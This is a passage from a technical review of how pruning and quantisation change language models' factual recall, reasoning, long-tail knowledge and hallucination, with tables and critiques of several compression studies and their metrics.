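1. Decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and measure the disagreement rate on a small trial set to work out how many questions the test needs.
2. Give both models the same questions, prompts and batches. Run the dense model again with the batches rearranged, to see how many answers change without any compression.
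3. Report how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, along with the accuracy and its confidence interval. Publish the individual answers and the score for every option, so that others can apply a different scoring rule.
4. Check whether the result holds under another reasonable scoring rule. For refusals and other free text, have people label responses from both models, especially those for which the automatic verdict changed.
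5. Repeat the compression with several samples of calibration text before ranking methods.
6. Alongside ECE, report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how often the model gives each answer.
7. Test rare facts, languages and groups separately, with enough questions for each. With 200 questions and 10% disagreement, a test has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence only if the margin is about 6.5 points or wider, so a small subgroup can lose several points unnoticed.

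## What happens to stored facts and to reasoning

Researchers disagree about what pruning damages first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that models lose stored facts early but can still use information in the prompt after pruning removes well over half their weights. Von Rad and colleagues, however, concluded that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning collapses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two studies test and score these abilities.

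### Recalling facts and using the prompt

Almost every language task needs both stored knowledge and information from the prompt, so Jin and colleagues chose tests that depend on the two to different degrees. In closed-book tests, the prompt contains only a question, and the model has to recall the answer. In open-book tests, the prompt also contains a text that gives the answer. In "overriding" tests, the text contradicts the real answer with a made-up one, and the model is marked correct only if it gives the made-up answer.

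The last group of tests requires almost no world knowledge. The prompt lists 32 examples, each with four whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a label. The model then has to label a new set of numbers. A hidden rule determines the labels, and the researchers drew 2,048 random rules of each type.

They pruned OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B with SparseGPT. The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 40% to below 38%.

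| What the model has to do | Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the answer | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall the answer | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in the prompt | TriviaQA, with source text | 50% |
| Find the answer in the prompt | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Follow a text that contradicts a known fact | DissentQA | 70% |
| Learn a rule from examples | Linear boundary | 60% |
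| Learn a rule from examples | Small neural network | 60% |
| Learn a rule from examples | Decision tree | 70% |

The two TriviaQA results are the most useful comparison because their questions come from the same collection. Supplying the source text raised the tolerable sparsity from 30% to 50%. The two sets of questions are not identical, because only 881 of the 7,993 questions had a source text short enough to fit in the prompt.

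Some scores even rose after pruning, such as OPT-30B's accuracy on DissentQA, which improved by 9.7%. This may be a side effect of weaker recall, because a model that can no longer retrieve the real answer is less likely to give it instead of the one in the text.

The results for learning rules are less convincing. Two of the three tests have only two possible labels, so guessing is right half the time. If a dense model scored 65% on such a test, a 5% relative loss would lower its score to about 62% and remove more than a fifth of its margin over guessing. The tests also barely distinguish large models from small ones, since unpruned OPT models with 1.3 billion and 30 billion weights differed by at most 1.8% on them. However, when Jin and colleagues made the linear test harder by adding more numbers to each example, the pruned models still did about as well as the dense ones.

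Smaller dense models showed the same pattern as pruned ones. Moving from OPT-30B to OPT-13B lowered accuracy by more than 5% on both closed-book tests, but a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% when the answer was in the prompt. The early loss of facts therefore seems to come from having fewer weights rather than from SparseGPT itself. Jin and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, whereas one small, general mechanism could handle many tasks that depend only on the prompt.

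*Compressing LLMs* (2023), a study mainly of the chat model Vicuna, also found that compression considerably damaged knowledge learned in training, but that compressed models did quite well when the prompt supplied the knowledge. A pruned model that will answer factual questions is therefore worth connecting to a search system that puts relevant documents in the prompt.

### Pruning compared with quantisation

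Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, compared magnitude pruning with 8-bit quantisation, applying each to the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both. They tested BERT and similar models on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". For Vicuna-7B and other models that generate text, they averaged scores on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), PIQA (which of two ways of doing an everyday task works) and WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to). These three tests give two options per question and depend much less on stored facts than LAMA does.

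Removing up to about 30% of the weights did little harm, but performance fell rapidly beyond 50%. Pruning 30–50% of the feed-forward weights did more damage than pruning the same share of the attention weights in the BERT-type models, but less in the text-generating models.

The two results may differ because the tests measure different things. LAMA tests recall. Preliminary experiments by Jin and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers matter more than attention layers for recalling facts. Pruning attention in Vicuna could have made it worse at handling the question without damaging its stored facts.

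Quantisation did surprising damage, almost all of it in the feed-forward layers. The table shows accuracy after 8-bit rounding. T-REx is the largest part of LAMA.

| Model and test | Original | Attention rounded | Feed-forward rounded | All layers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, T-REx | 30.3% | 29.9% | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| BERT-large, T-REx | 30.5% | 30.5% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, BoolQ | 76.6% | 76.5% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
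| Vicuna-7B, PIQA | 77.8% | 76.7% | 65.6% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, WinoGrande | 67.3% | 67.8% | 58.3% | 53.9% |

After full quantisation, Vicuna scored below 62.1% on BoolQ, the score a program would get by always giving the more common answer. In these models, feed-forward layers hold two to three times as many weights as attention layers, which partly explains the difference between the middle columns.

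These losses reflect the rounding method more than 8-bit storage itself. SmoothQuant, which also uses 8 bits, kept 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's average knowledge score in tests by von Rad and colleagues. Namburi and colleagues used a simpler method that spaces 256 values evenly across a range. The few unusually large features in big transformers could stretch this range. If it runs from −100 to 100, neighbouring values are about 0.78 apart, and every number between −1 and 1 is rounded to −0.78, 0 or 0.78.

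Namburi and colleagues also pruned the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next word. After they removed just 20% of its weights, the text-generating models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. SparseGPT and Wanda normally don't prune this layer.

### Knowledge scores that hold up while reasoning falls

Von Rad and colleagues based their conclusion on average retention across two groups of tests. They report that Llama-3.1-8B, with half its weights pruned by Wanda, retained 83.66% of its performance on knowledge tests and 40.15% on reasoning tests. The next table shows the individual results.

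| Group | Test | Dense | Pruned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.38% | 40.59% | 66% |
| Knowledge | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 53.50% | 44.97% | 84% |
| Knowledge | ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 77.74% | 68.18% | 88% |
| Knowledge | HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 79.12% | 68.23% | 86% |
| Knowledge | PIQA (everyday tasks) | 80.69% | 76.01% | 94% |
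| Reasoning | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.80% | 19.48% | 25% |
| Reasoning | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 30.20% | 7.60% | 25% |
| Reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 33.33% | 23.30% | 70% |

HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense and raise the knowledge average. MMLU, which covers the widest range of academic facts, has by far the lowest retention in the group. In all five tests, the model only has to score the right option above the wrong ones, which is easier than producing the fact itself, as in the closed-book tests that Jin and colleagues used.

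Guessing also inflates retention on multiple-choice tests. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. If such a model replaced Llama-3.1-8B, its retention would be 25/61.38, or 41%. A fairer measure counts only the part of the score above guessing:

retention above chance = (compressed score − guessing score) / (dense score − guessing score)

For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this gives

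(40.59 − 25) / (61.38 − 25) = 15.59 / 36.38 = 43%

and for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 71.76% to 67.00%,

(67.00 − 25) / (71.76 − 25) = 42.00 / 46.76 = 90%

The same pruning method at the same sparsity therefore removed more than half of one model's above-chance score and a tenth of the other's. The table shows the same calculation for other versions. GSM8K and MATH-500 scores need no correction for chance, because the model has to write out the answer and a random number is almost never right.

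| Model | Version | MMLU, plain | MMLU, above chance | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 46% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 56% |
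| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 93% | 89% | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda, 2:4 | 76% | 63% | 45% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 77% | 65% | 48% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

With the 2:4 pattern, Llama-3.1-8B is close to guessing on MMLU, even though it keeps almost half of its original score. It has lost nearly all of its knowledge and mathematical ability, so comparing how well each survived no longer makes sense. In Qwen2.5-7B at 50% sparsity, MMLU and GSM8K scores fell by similar proportions, and only the score on MATH-500, which tests harder mathematics, fell much more.

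Reasoning still does worse than knowledge in both models after the correction. For Llama-3.1-8B with 50% Wanda pruning, correcting all eight tests lowers the knowledge average from 84% to 72% and the reasoning average from 40% to 17%. The reasoning average falls because GPQA-Diamond is also a four-option test and the pruned model scored below 25% on it, which is counted as zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages fall from 90% to 84% for knowledge and from 79% to 73% for reasoning. However, it is wrong to say that Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its academic knowledge.

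The correction also doesn't make MMLU a test of recall. Some of its questions need calculation, and a model that can rule out two wrong options will score 50% on average by guessing between the other two.

### Why multi-step problems suffer more

Retention on MMLU and retention on GSM8K are hard to compare, because a mathematics problem can require several correct steps in a row. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, success at each step were independent, and one mistake spoiled the answer, Llama-3.1-8B's original score of 76.80% would correspond to 93.6% accuracy per step, since 0.936⁴ = 0.768. The pruned model's 19.48% would correspond to 66.4% per step. The model would have kept 71% of its per-step accuracy but only 25% of its score.

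Real problems vary in length and their steps are not independent, so this does not show that pruned models kept their ability to do single steps as well as they kept their knowledge. But a moderate loss at each step can cause a large fall in the final score. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors may similarly build up over a long solution in quantised models.

This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the tasks that heavily pruned models could still do supply the necessary information and ask for one short answer. GSM8K also supplies the information, but the model has to do arithmetic and keep track of its own intermediate results. Jin and colleagues did not test any task of this kind, so their finding about using the prompt doesn't show how pruning affects reasoning in general.

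Merullo and colleagues' edit of OLMo-2 7B harmed factual recall more than logical reasoning, but less than mathematics with a lot of arithmetic. Some kinds of reasoning therefore held up better than factual recall and others worse. Their edit wasn't ordinary pruning, though, and the same order may not hold for Wanda or SparseGPT.

Von Rad and colleagues also pruned only one part of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, such as the attention layers or the first half of the network, removing 9.62% of all the model's weights in each case. The model kept 93–97% of its knowledge score but only 10–21% of its reasoning score. They take this as evidence that reasoning is fragile wherever the pruning happens. Yet removing 50% of the weights throughout the same model left 40–48% of its reasoning score, so the much lighter cut did far more harm to reasoning. They do not explain this, and until someone does, the experiment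 is weak evidence about where reasoning is located.

### Model size and the form of the answer

When compressed, small models lose much more of their mathematical ability than large ones. Von Rad and colleagues compressed Qwen-3 models of six sizes and tested them on GSM8K.

| Weights | Dense | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41.3% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 34.2% |
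| 1.7 billion | 69.0% | 12.1% | 17.9% | 49.7% |
| 4 billion | 84.5% | 57.8% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| 8 billion | 88.0% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| 14 billion | 89.3% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| 32 billion | 71.7% | 72.6% | 0.8% | 65.0% |

Up to 14 billion weights, larger models generally kept more of their score after Wanda pruning, from 12% for the smallest to 88% for the 14-billion one. The 32-billion model in the last row doesn't fit this trend. Even before pruning, it scored lower than models a quarter and half its size, and SparseGPT reduced its score to almost zero even though the resulting perplexity (7.91) was better than that of the Wanda version (8.69). A fault in how the models wrote their answers, or in how the software read them, is a more likely cause than a complete loss of arithmetic.

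Ning and colleagues show how much the form of an answer can matter by scoring GSM8K in two ways. Strict matching accepts only a number that follows a set phrase, while flexible matching accepts the number anywhere in the response. They pruned their models with SparseGPT, but used instructions and responses as calibration text instead of the web pages Frantar and Alistarh used.

| Model | Version | Strict | Flexible |
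|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Dense | 27.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 14.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SparseGPT, 50% | 47.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 39.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 71.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 51.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 10.8% | 11.7% |

Under strict matching, which requires the answer to appear with an expected phrase, pruning half of Qwen2.5-14B's weights raised its mathematics score by 20 points, and 4-bit quantisation nearly halved it. Under flexible matching, the score hardly changed in either case, so compression mainly changed how often the model used the expected phrase. Llama-3.1-8B's losses from pruning are large under both rules, so they must be mostly real.

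Llama-3.1-8B kept 64% of its flexible score here, compared with 48% when von Rad and colleagues pruned it to the same sparsity with SparseGPT. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the gap. The calibration text may also contribute, since including worked problems in it reduces the loss of reasoning.

### Broad and specialised knowledge

If pruning discards what the calibration text rarely uses, obscure facts should disappear before common ones. To test this, Ning and colleagues compared results on two sets of multiple-choice questions. C-Eval has 13,948 questions from Chinese examinations in many subjects. RoleEval has 6,000 questions, in Chinese and English, about real people and fictional characters, which they treat as long-tail knowledge. They conclude that compressed models usually retain broad knowledge better than long-tail knowledge, and that pruning widens the gap.

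Their retention figures are not corrected for guessing, which distorts them more on RoleEval because the dense models score lower there. The table makes this correction, assuming that guessing earns 25% on both tests. It covers SparseGPT at 50% sparsity and uses the Chinese half of RoleEval.

| Model | C-Eval score | RoleEval score | C-Eval, above chance | RoleEval, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
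| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% → 66.7% | 52.5% → 41.4% | 77% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0% → 70.0% | 60.5% → 47.5% | 77% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.2% → 77.9% | 61.7% → 50.8% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% → 38.3% | 39.5% → 30.6% | 47% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5% → 58.3% | 53.0% → 43.1% | 78% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 58.3% → 42.7% | 50.5% → 34.8% | 53% | 38% |

All six models lost a larger share of their above-chance score on RoleEval than on C-Eval. Without the correction for chance, Llama-3.1-8B would look like an exception, since it kept 77% of its RoleEval score and 72% of its C-Eval score, but only because its original RoleEval score was already close to chance.

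Quantisation usually did less harm, although the method mattered. GPTQ at 4 bits left Llama-3.1-8B with 90% of its above-chance score on C-Eval but only 59% on the Chinese half of RoleEval. AWQ, also at 4 bits, left it with 94% and 97% respectively.

It is less certain that rarity causes the gap. Nobody counted how often the facts in either test occur in the models' training data, and some of the people and characters in RoleEval may be famous. The dense models also scored lower on RoleEval, and compression changes uncertain answers more often than confident ones. The two Llama models may also have lost knowledge expressed in Chinese as much as knowledge about characters, since on the English half of RoleEval, pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 52% of its above-chance score and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 79%, slightly more than each kept on C-Eval.

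Ning and colleagues report separate RoleEval results for prompts with no worked examples and prompts with five. The two sets of results are identical to four decimal places for most models, so the five-example results don't independently confirm the others.

A better test would sort facts by how often they appear in the training text and compare how much is forgotten at each frequency, preferably among facts that the dense model recalls with similar confidence. This is possible for models with public training data, such as Pythia. Among the studies described here, the closest evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, whose edit generally damaged the rarer kinds of facts most.

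### Whether lost facts are erased or harder to reach

A pruned model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the fact in its remaining weights. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, call such knowledge "displaced" rather than "forgotten". Displaced knowledge might be recovered with little effort, while a forgotten fact has to be taught again or supplied in the prompt.

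They compared two repairs, LoRA and prompt tuning, on LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B models that had been compressed by either 3-bit quantisation with GPTQ or 50% pruning with SparseGPT. LoRA trains small matrices whose output is added to that of the model's layers. Prompt tuning leaves the network unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before every input. Each repair used about 41 million tokens of general text. The researchers also built a version of prompt tuning that holds two trained sequences and selects whichever receives more attention from the input.

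Hoang and colleagues reasoned that LoRA can restore lost knowledge, but a trained prompt can only redirect the model to knowledge it still has. So if prompts work as well as LoRA, compression must have displaced the knowledge rather than erased it. The table gives the best accuracy for each repair method on the two tests closest to factual recall.

| Model and compression | Test | No repair | LoRA | Trained prompt |
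|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, pruned | TriviaQA | 28.9% | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, pruned | WebQuestions | 14.1% | 15.9% | 15.2% |
| OPT-6.7B, pruned | TriviaQA | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| OPT-6.7B, pruned | WebQuestions | 9.7% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| LLaMA-7B, 3-bit | TriviaQA | 33.0% | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| LLaMA-7B, 3-bit | WebQuestions | 18.0% | 17.9% | 21.6% |
| OPT-6.7B, 3-bit | TriviaQA | 17.9% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
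| OPT-6.7B, 3-bit | WebQuestions | 9.5% | 13.2% | 12.0% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that their experiments strongly support displacement. Their results for quantised LLaMA-7B fit that view, but those for the pruned version do not. On TriviaQA, LoRA raised the pruned model's score by 4.4 points, and the best prompt raised it by 2.0. Averaged over all nine tests, the pruned model scored almost the same with either repair (57.6% and 57.5%), compared with 57.2% without repair.

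The results tables give no scores for the dense models, so it is unclear how much of the loss from compression was recovered. A gain of two points could be most of that loss or a small part of it. The gain might not be recovery at all, because a trained prompt can teach a model to answer briefly or in the expected form, which could raise an undamaged model's score too. Applying the same repairs to the dense models would show how much of the gain is unrelated to compression.

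The reasoning behind the comparison is also doubtful. LoRA can help a model use facts it already stores as well as teach it new ones, and 41 million tokens of general text will contain the answers to only some of the test questions. LoRA's larger gain on pruned LLaMA-7B may therefore come partly from facts that were still in the weights. A better experiment would take the facts that a model can no longer recall after pruning, retrain it on half of them and test it on the other half. If the model also recalled the untrained half, and those facts appeared nowhere in the retraining text, pruning could not have erased them.

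Repeated attempts give some indication of which skills a pruned model still has. Ning and colleagues had models write 100 programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test that checks programs by running them. They counted how often a single program worked and how often at least one of the 100 did.

| Model | Version | One attempt | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | 70% | 86% |
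| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 49% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 17% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 63% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 37% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 12% | 18% |

At 50% sparsity, Qwen2.5-7B could still solve most of the problems that the dense model could, but less reliably. Llama-3.1-8B with the 2:4 pattern failed on most problems however many times it tried, which suggests a deeper loss. Repeated attempts are a weaker test of factual knowledge, because a model that names 100 different cities may well include the right birthplace by luck, whereas it is unlikely to produce a working program of any real length that way.

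## Whether pruned models hallucinate less

Chrysostomou and colleagues found that pruned models wrote summaries with fewer statements that the source document did not support, even though a model that has lost stored facts might be expected to make up more. The study is the main evidence that pruning reduces hallucination, but it measured only whether summaries were faithful to their sources. When models answer questions without a source, pruning generally makes them less truthful.

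### The summarisation experiment

Chrysostomou and colleagues started with seven instruction-tuned models. They dropped Falcon 7B and OPT-IML 1.3B because pruning had raised their perplexity too far, and dropped magnitude pruning for the same reason. They pruned the remaining models (Llama-2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B) with SparseGPT and with Wanda, both at 50% unstructured sparsity and in the 2:4 pattern. The results therefore apply to models whose perplexity stayed reasonably low after pruning.

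The models summarised documents from five collections:

| Collection | Documents | Average length in words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 311 | 634 | News |
| Polytope | 634 | 575 | News |
| SummEval | 100 | 408 | News |
| Legal Contracts | 85 | 238 | Terms of service |
| RCT | 53 | 308 | Abstracts of medical trials |

The three news collections come from the same set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which supplied 1,045 of the 1,183 documents. Each model summarised every document three times, with differently worded instructions each time, and the researchers averaged the scores.

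They measured hallucination with three automatic metrics. Two are versions of SummaC, which uses a separate model to score how strongly each sentence of the document supports each sentence of the summary. The simpler one, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these over the summary. SummaC-Conv uses a small trained network to combine all the scores for a summary sentence.

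The third metric, HaRiM+, works on tokens. Let p be the probability that a summarising model gives to a token when it has the document, and q the probability that a second model gives to the same token without the document. Then

HaRiM = average of (1 − p) · (1 − (p − q))

HaRiM+ = average of log p − 7 · HaRiM

The product in the first line is large when a token is unlikely given the document and more likely without it. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the product is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, it is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. A higher HaRiM+ score is meant to indicate a more faithful summary.

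Chrysostomou and colleagues then calculated a "hallucination risk ratio":

risk ratio = dense model's score / pruned model's score

Higher scores are better on all three metrics, so a ratio below 1 means that the pruned model did better. For example, if the dense model scores 0.60 and the pruned one 0.75, the ratio is 0.80. The metrics do not count hallucinations, so this ratio does not mean that a fifth of them disappeared.

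The pruned model had a significantly lower risk of hallucination in 284 of 300 comparisons, which covered every combination of five models, five collections, two pruning methods, two sparsity patterns and three metrics. The table shows the average ratios for SparseGPT.

| Model | SummaC-ZS, 50% | SummaC-ZS, 2:4 | HaRiM+, 50% | HaRiM+, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
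| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The HaRiM+ columns are hard to interpret. Under the formula above, HaRiM+ is never above zero, because log p is at most zero and HaRiM is at least zero. Dividing one negative score by another reverses the meaning of the ratio. If the dense model scored −3 and the pruned model −2.5, the pruned model would be better but the ratio would be 1.2. The researchers may have changed the sign before dividing, though their formulas don't include that step. The 200 comparisons that use SummaC are safer to rely on.

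### What the automatic metrics leave out

SummaC gives high scores to summaries that copy the article. A program that returned the first sentence of every article would score close to the maximum, because the article supports its own first sentence.

Omitting or repeating content can also raise the score. Suppose a summary has three sentences with a support value of 0.9 and one invented sentence with a value of 0.1, for an average of 0.70. If a pruned model writes only the three supported sentences, the average rises to 0.90 and the risk ratio is 0.78. If it instead keeps the invented sentence but adds four repetitions of the supported ones, the average still rises, to 0.80, and the ratio is 0.88.

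Some of the pruned models with the lowest ratios also wrote worse summaries. Chrysostomou and colleagues measured quality with BERTScore, which estimates how close a summary is in meaning to one written by a person. The lowest ratio in the study was 0.39, for Llama-2 7B on FactCC after 2:4 pruning with Wanda. That pruning also lowered the model's BERTScore from 84.60 to 80.57. On the medical abstracts, the same kind of pruning reduced OPT-IML 30B's BERTScore from 83.12 to 70.64, a very large drop on this scale, yet the SummaC-ZS ratio was a favourable 0.77.

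These are extreme cases. With SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, the pruned models did significantly better than the dense ones in 19 of 100 quality comparisons and significantly worse in 11. With Wanda, they did better in 20 and worse in 26. However, these comparisons include ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the human-written summary and can also rise when a model copies.

### What human readers found

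Human judgements are a better test. Two people compared summaries of 100 news articles by a dense model and by the same model pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, without knowing which was which. A third person settled disagreements. The table shows how many times they picked each model's summary.

| Question | Llama-2 7B, dense | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, dense | Mistral 7B, pruned |
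|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Which omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Which is more repetitive? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Which is closer to the document's meaning? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

The paper describes the first row as the number of summaries containing hallucinations, but the readers chose the worse of two summaries, so a pair with equally serious errors would count for neither model.

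For Llama-2 7B, the reduction in hallucination is probably real. If pruning made no difference, a split as uneven as 31 to 14 would occur about 2% of the time. But the evidence that pruning caused omissions is just as strong, since a split as uneven as 5 to 18 would occur about 1% of the time. For Mistral 7B, the 12 to 10 split is no evidence of an effect, although the automatic metrics showed a clear improvement, with an average SummaC-ZS ratio of 0.81.

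The omissions make the Llama-2 result harder to interpret. Suppose a dense model's summary contains ten claims, two of them unsupported, and a pruned model's summary contains five, one of them unsupported. Readers would find more hallucinations in the dense summary, but a fifth of the claims are unsupported in both. To tell whether pruning reduces the share of unsupported claims or only the number of claims, researchers would have to count the claims in each summary as well as the errors.

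Omission may not explain the whole difference, because Chrysostomou and colleagues report that major factual errors accounted for most of it. Copying doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a sentence can be false even when almost all its words come from the source. One summary of an article about the game show *The Price Is Right* said that the contestant had accidentally revealed the answer to a guessing game. In the article, the show's model, who was presenting the prize, revealed it.

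### Why pruned models might stay closer to the source

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so makes the model rely more on the document. As evidence, they report that in 114 of 150 comparisons, summaries from 2:4 models, which had the lower risk ratios, shared more wording with the source than summaries from 50% unstructured models. Across sparsity levels from 10% to 50%, risk generally fell as shared wording increased. For Mistral 7B, the correlation was as strong as −0.97.

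These correlations rest on only five sparsity levels, and any two quantities that change steadily with sparsity will be correlated. Copying also doesn't explain the Llama-2 results well. Those models' shared wording decreased until about 30% sparsity and increased only after that. But the SummaC-ZS ratio of Llama-2 13B pruned with Wanda fell from 0.98 at 10% sparsity to 0.90 at 30%, so something other than copying must account for that early improvement.

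More copying also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything, because pruning may only have made it worse at paraphrasing. A longer or more repetitive summary can also share more wording with the document, since the document is much longer than any summary.

The best support for the forgetting explanation comes from a task other than summarization. Jin, Clement and colleagues found that pruned OPT-30B was better than the dense model at following a text that contradicted a known fact. Researchers could test summaries in a similar way by changing a well-known detail in each article, such as a boxer's birthplace, and counting how often dense and pruned models put the real one back. If forgetting is the cause, pruned models should do so less often.

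It is unclear whether the benefit extends to current models. All five models in the study date from 2022 or 2023, and the longest document had only 1,838 words. The readers saw a difference in hallucination in 45 of the Llama-2 pairs but only 22 of the Mistral pairs, so Mistral may have made fewer errors before pruning, which would leave less room for improvement. The same could be true of newer models, but two models are too few to show a trend.

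### Answering without a source

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. One is about what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. Ning and colleagues scored models on it in two ways. In the first, the model has to give the best answer a higher probability than every other option. In the second, the model writes its own answer, and a metric called BLEURT estimates how similar that answer is to reference answers. Higher scores are better, and they can be negative.

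The table shows the results for dense models, then for SparseGPT at 50% unstructured sparsity and in the 2:4 pattern.

| Model | Chose the best answer | BLEURT score of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4% → 43.0% → 42.8% | −0.63 → −0.58 → −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% → 48.7% → 44.4% | −0.67 → −0.61 → −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.3% → 45.5% → 44.8% | −0.67 → −0.61 → −0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% → 31.8% → 28.5% | −0.60 → −0.22 → −0.18 |
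| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.1% → 41.7% → 35.0% | −0.26 → 0.15 → 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3% → 32.4% → 32.1% | −0.64 → −0.51 → −0.35 |

All 12 pruned models were worse at choosing the best answer, but 11 of them wrote answers that were more similar to the references, as measured by BLEURT. A developer who looked only at BLEURT would conclude that pruning had made the models more truthful. Ning and colleagues attribute the higher BLEURT scores to a change in style rather than in truthfulness.

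Their results for quantisation support this reading. Two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B chose the best answer about equally often (37.9% with AWQ and 38.8% with GPTQ), but their BLEURT scores were far apart, at −0.79 and −0.42. BLEURT measures how similar sentences are, and a false sentence can differ from a true one by a single word.

In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a more direct measure. They pruned the models with Wanda at 50% sparsity, then had GPT-4o judge whether each written answer to the TruthfulQA questions was truthful and whether it was informative.

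| Model | Truthful, dense → pruned | Informative, dense → pruned | Chose the best answer, dense → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% → 55.1% | 27.5% → 23.7% | 38.6% → 29.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 67.8% → 60.1% | 57.5% → 50.3% | 33.5% → 24.1% |

Pruning made written answers less truthful, which matches the multiple-choice scores but not the BLEURT scores. The researchers also tried DoLa, which picks each token by comparing the predictions of different layers. It raised the share of truthful answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 64.1% for the dense model and 59.2% for the pruned one, but the gap between them stayed at about five points.

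Von Rad and colleagues used the broader truthfulness score from *TrustLLM*, which covers hallucination, misinformation and giving in to the user's opinions. The next table shows how much of the dense model's score each version kept.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 89% | 94% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 92% | 97% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 56% | 87% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 84% | 91% |
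| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93% | 94% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 91% | 93% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 91% | 95% |

None of the 17 compressed models in the study, including three distilled ones, was more truthful than its original. Truthfulness generally fell along with performance on ordinary tasks. Pruning at 50% did about as well as quantisation on truthfulness, but compared less favourably with it on most of the reasoning tests.

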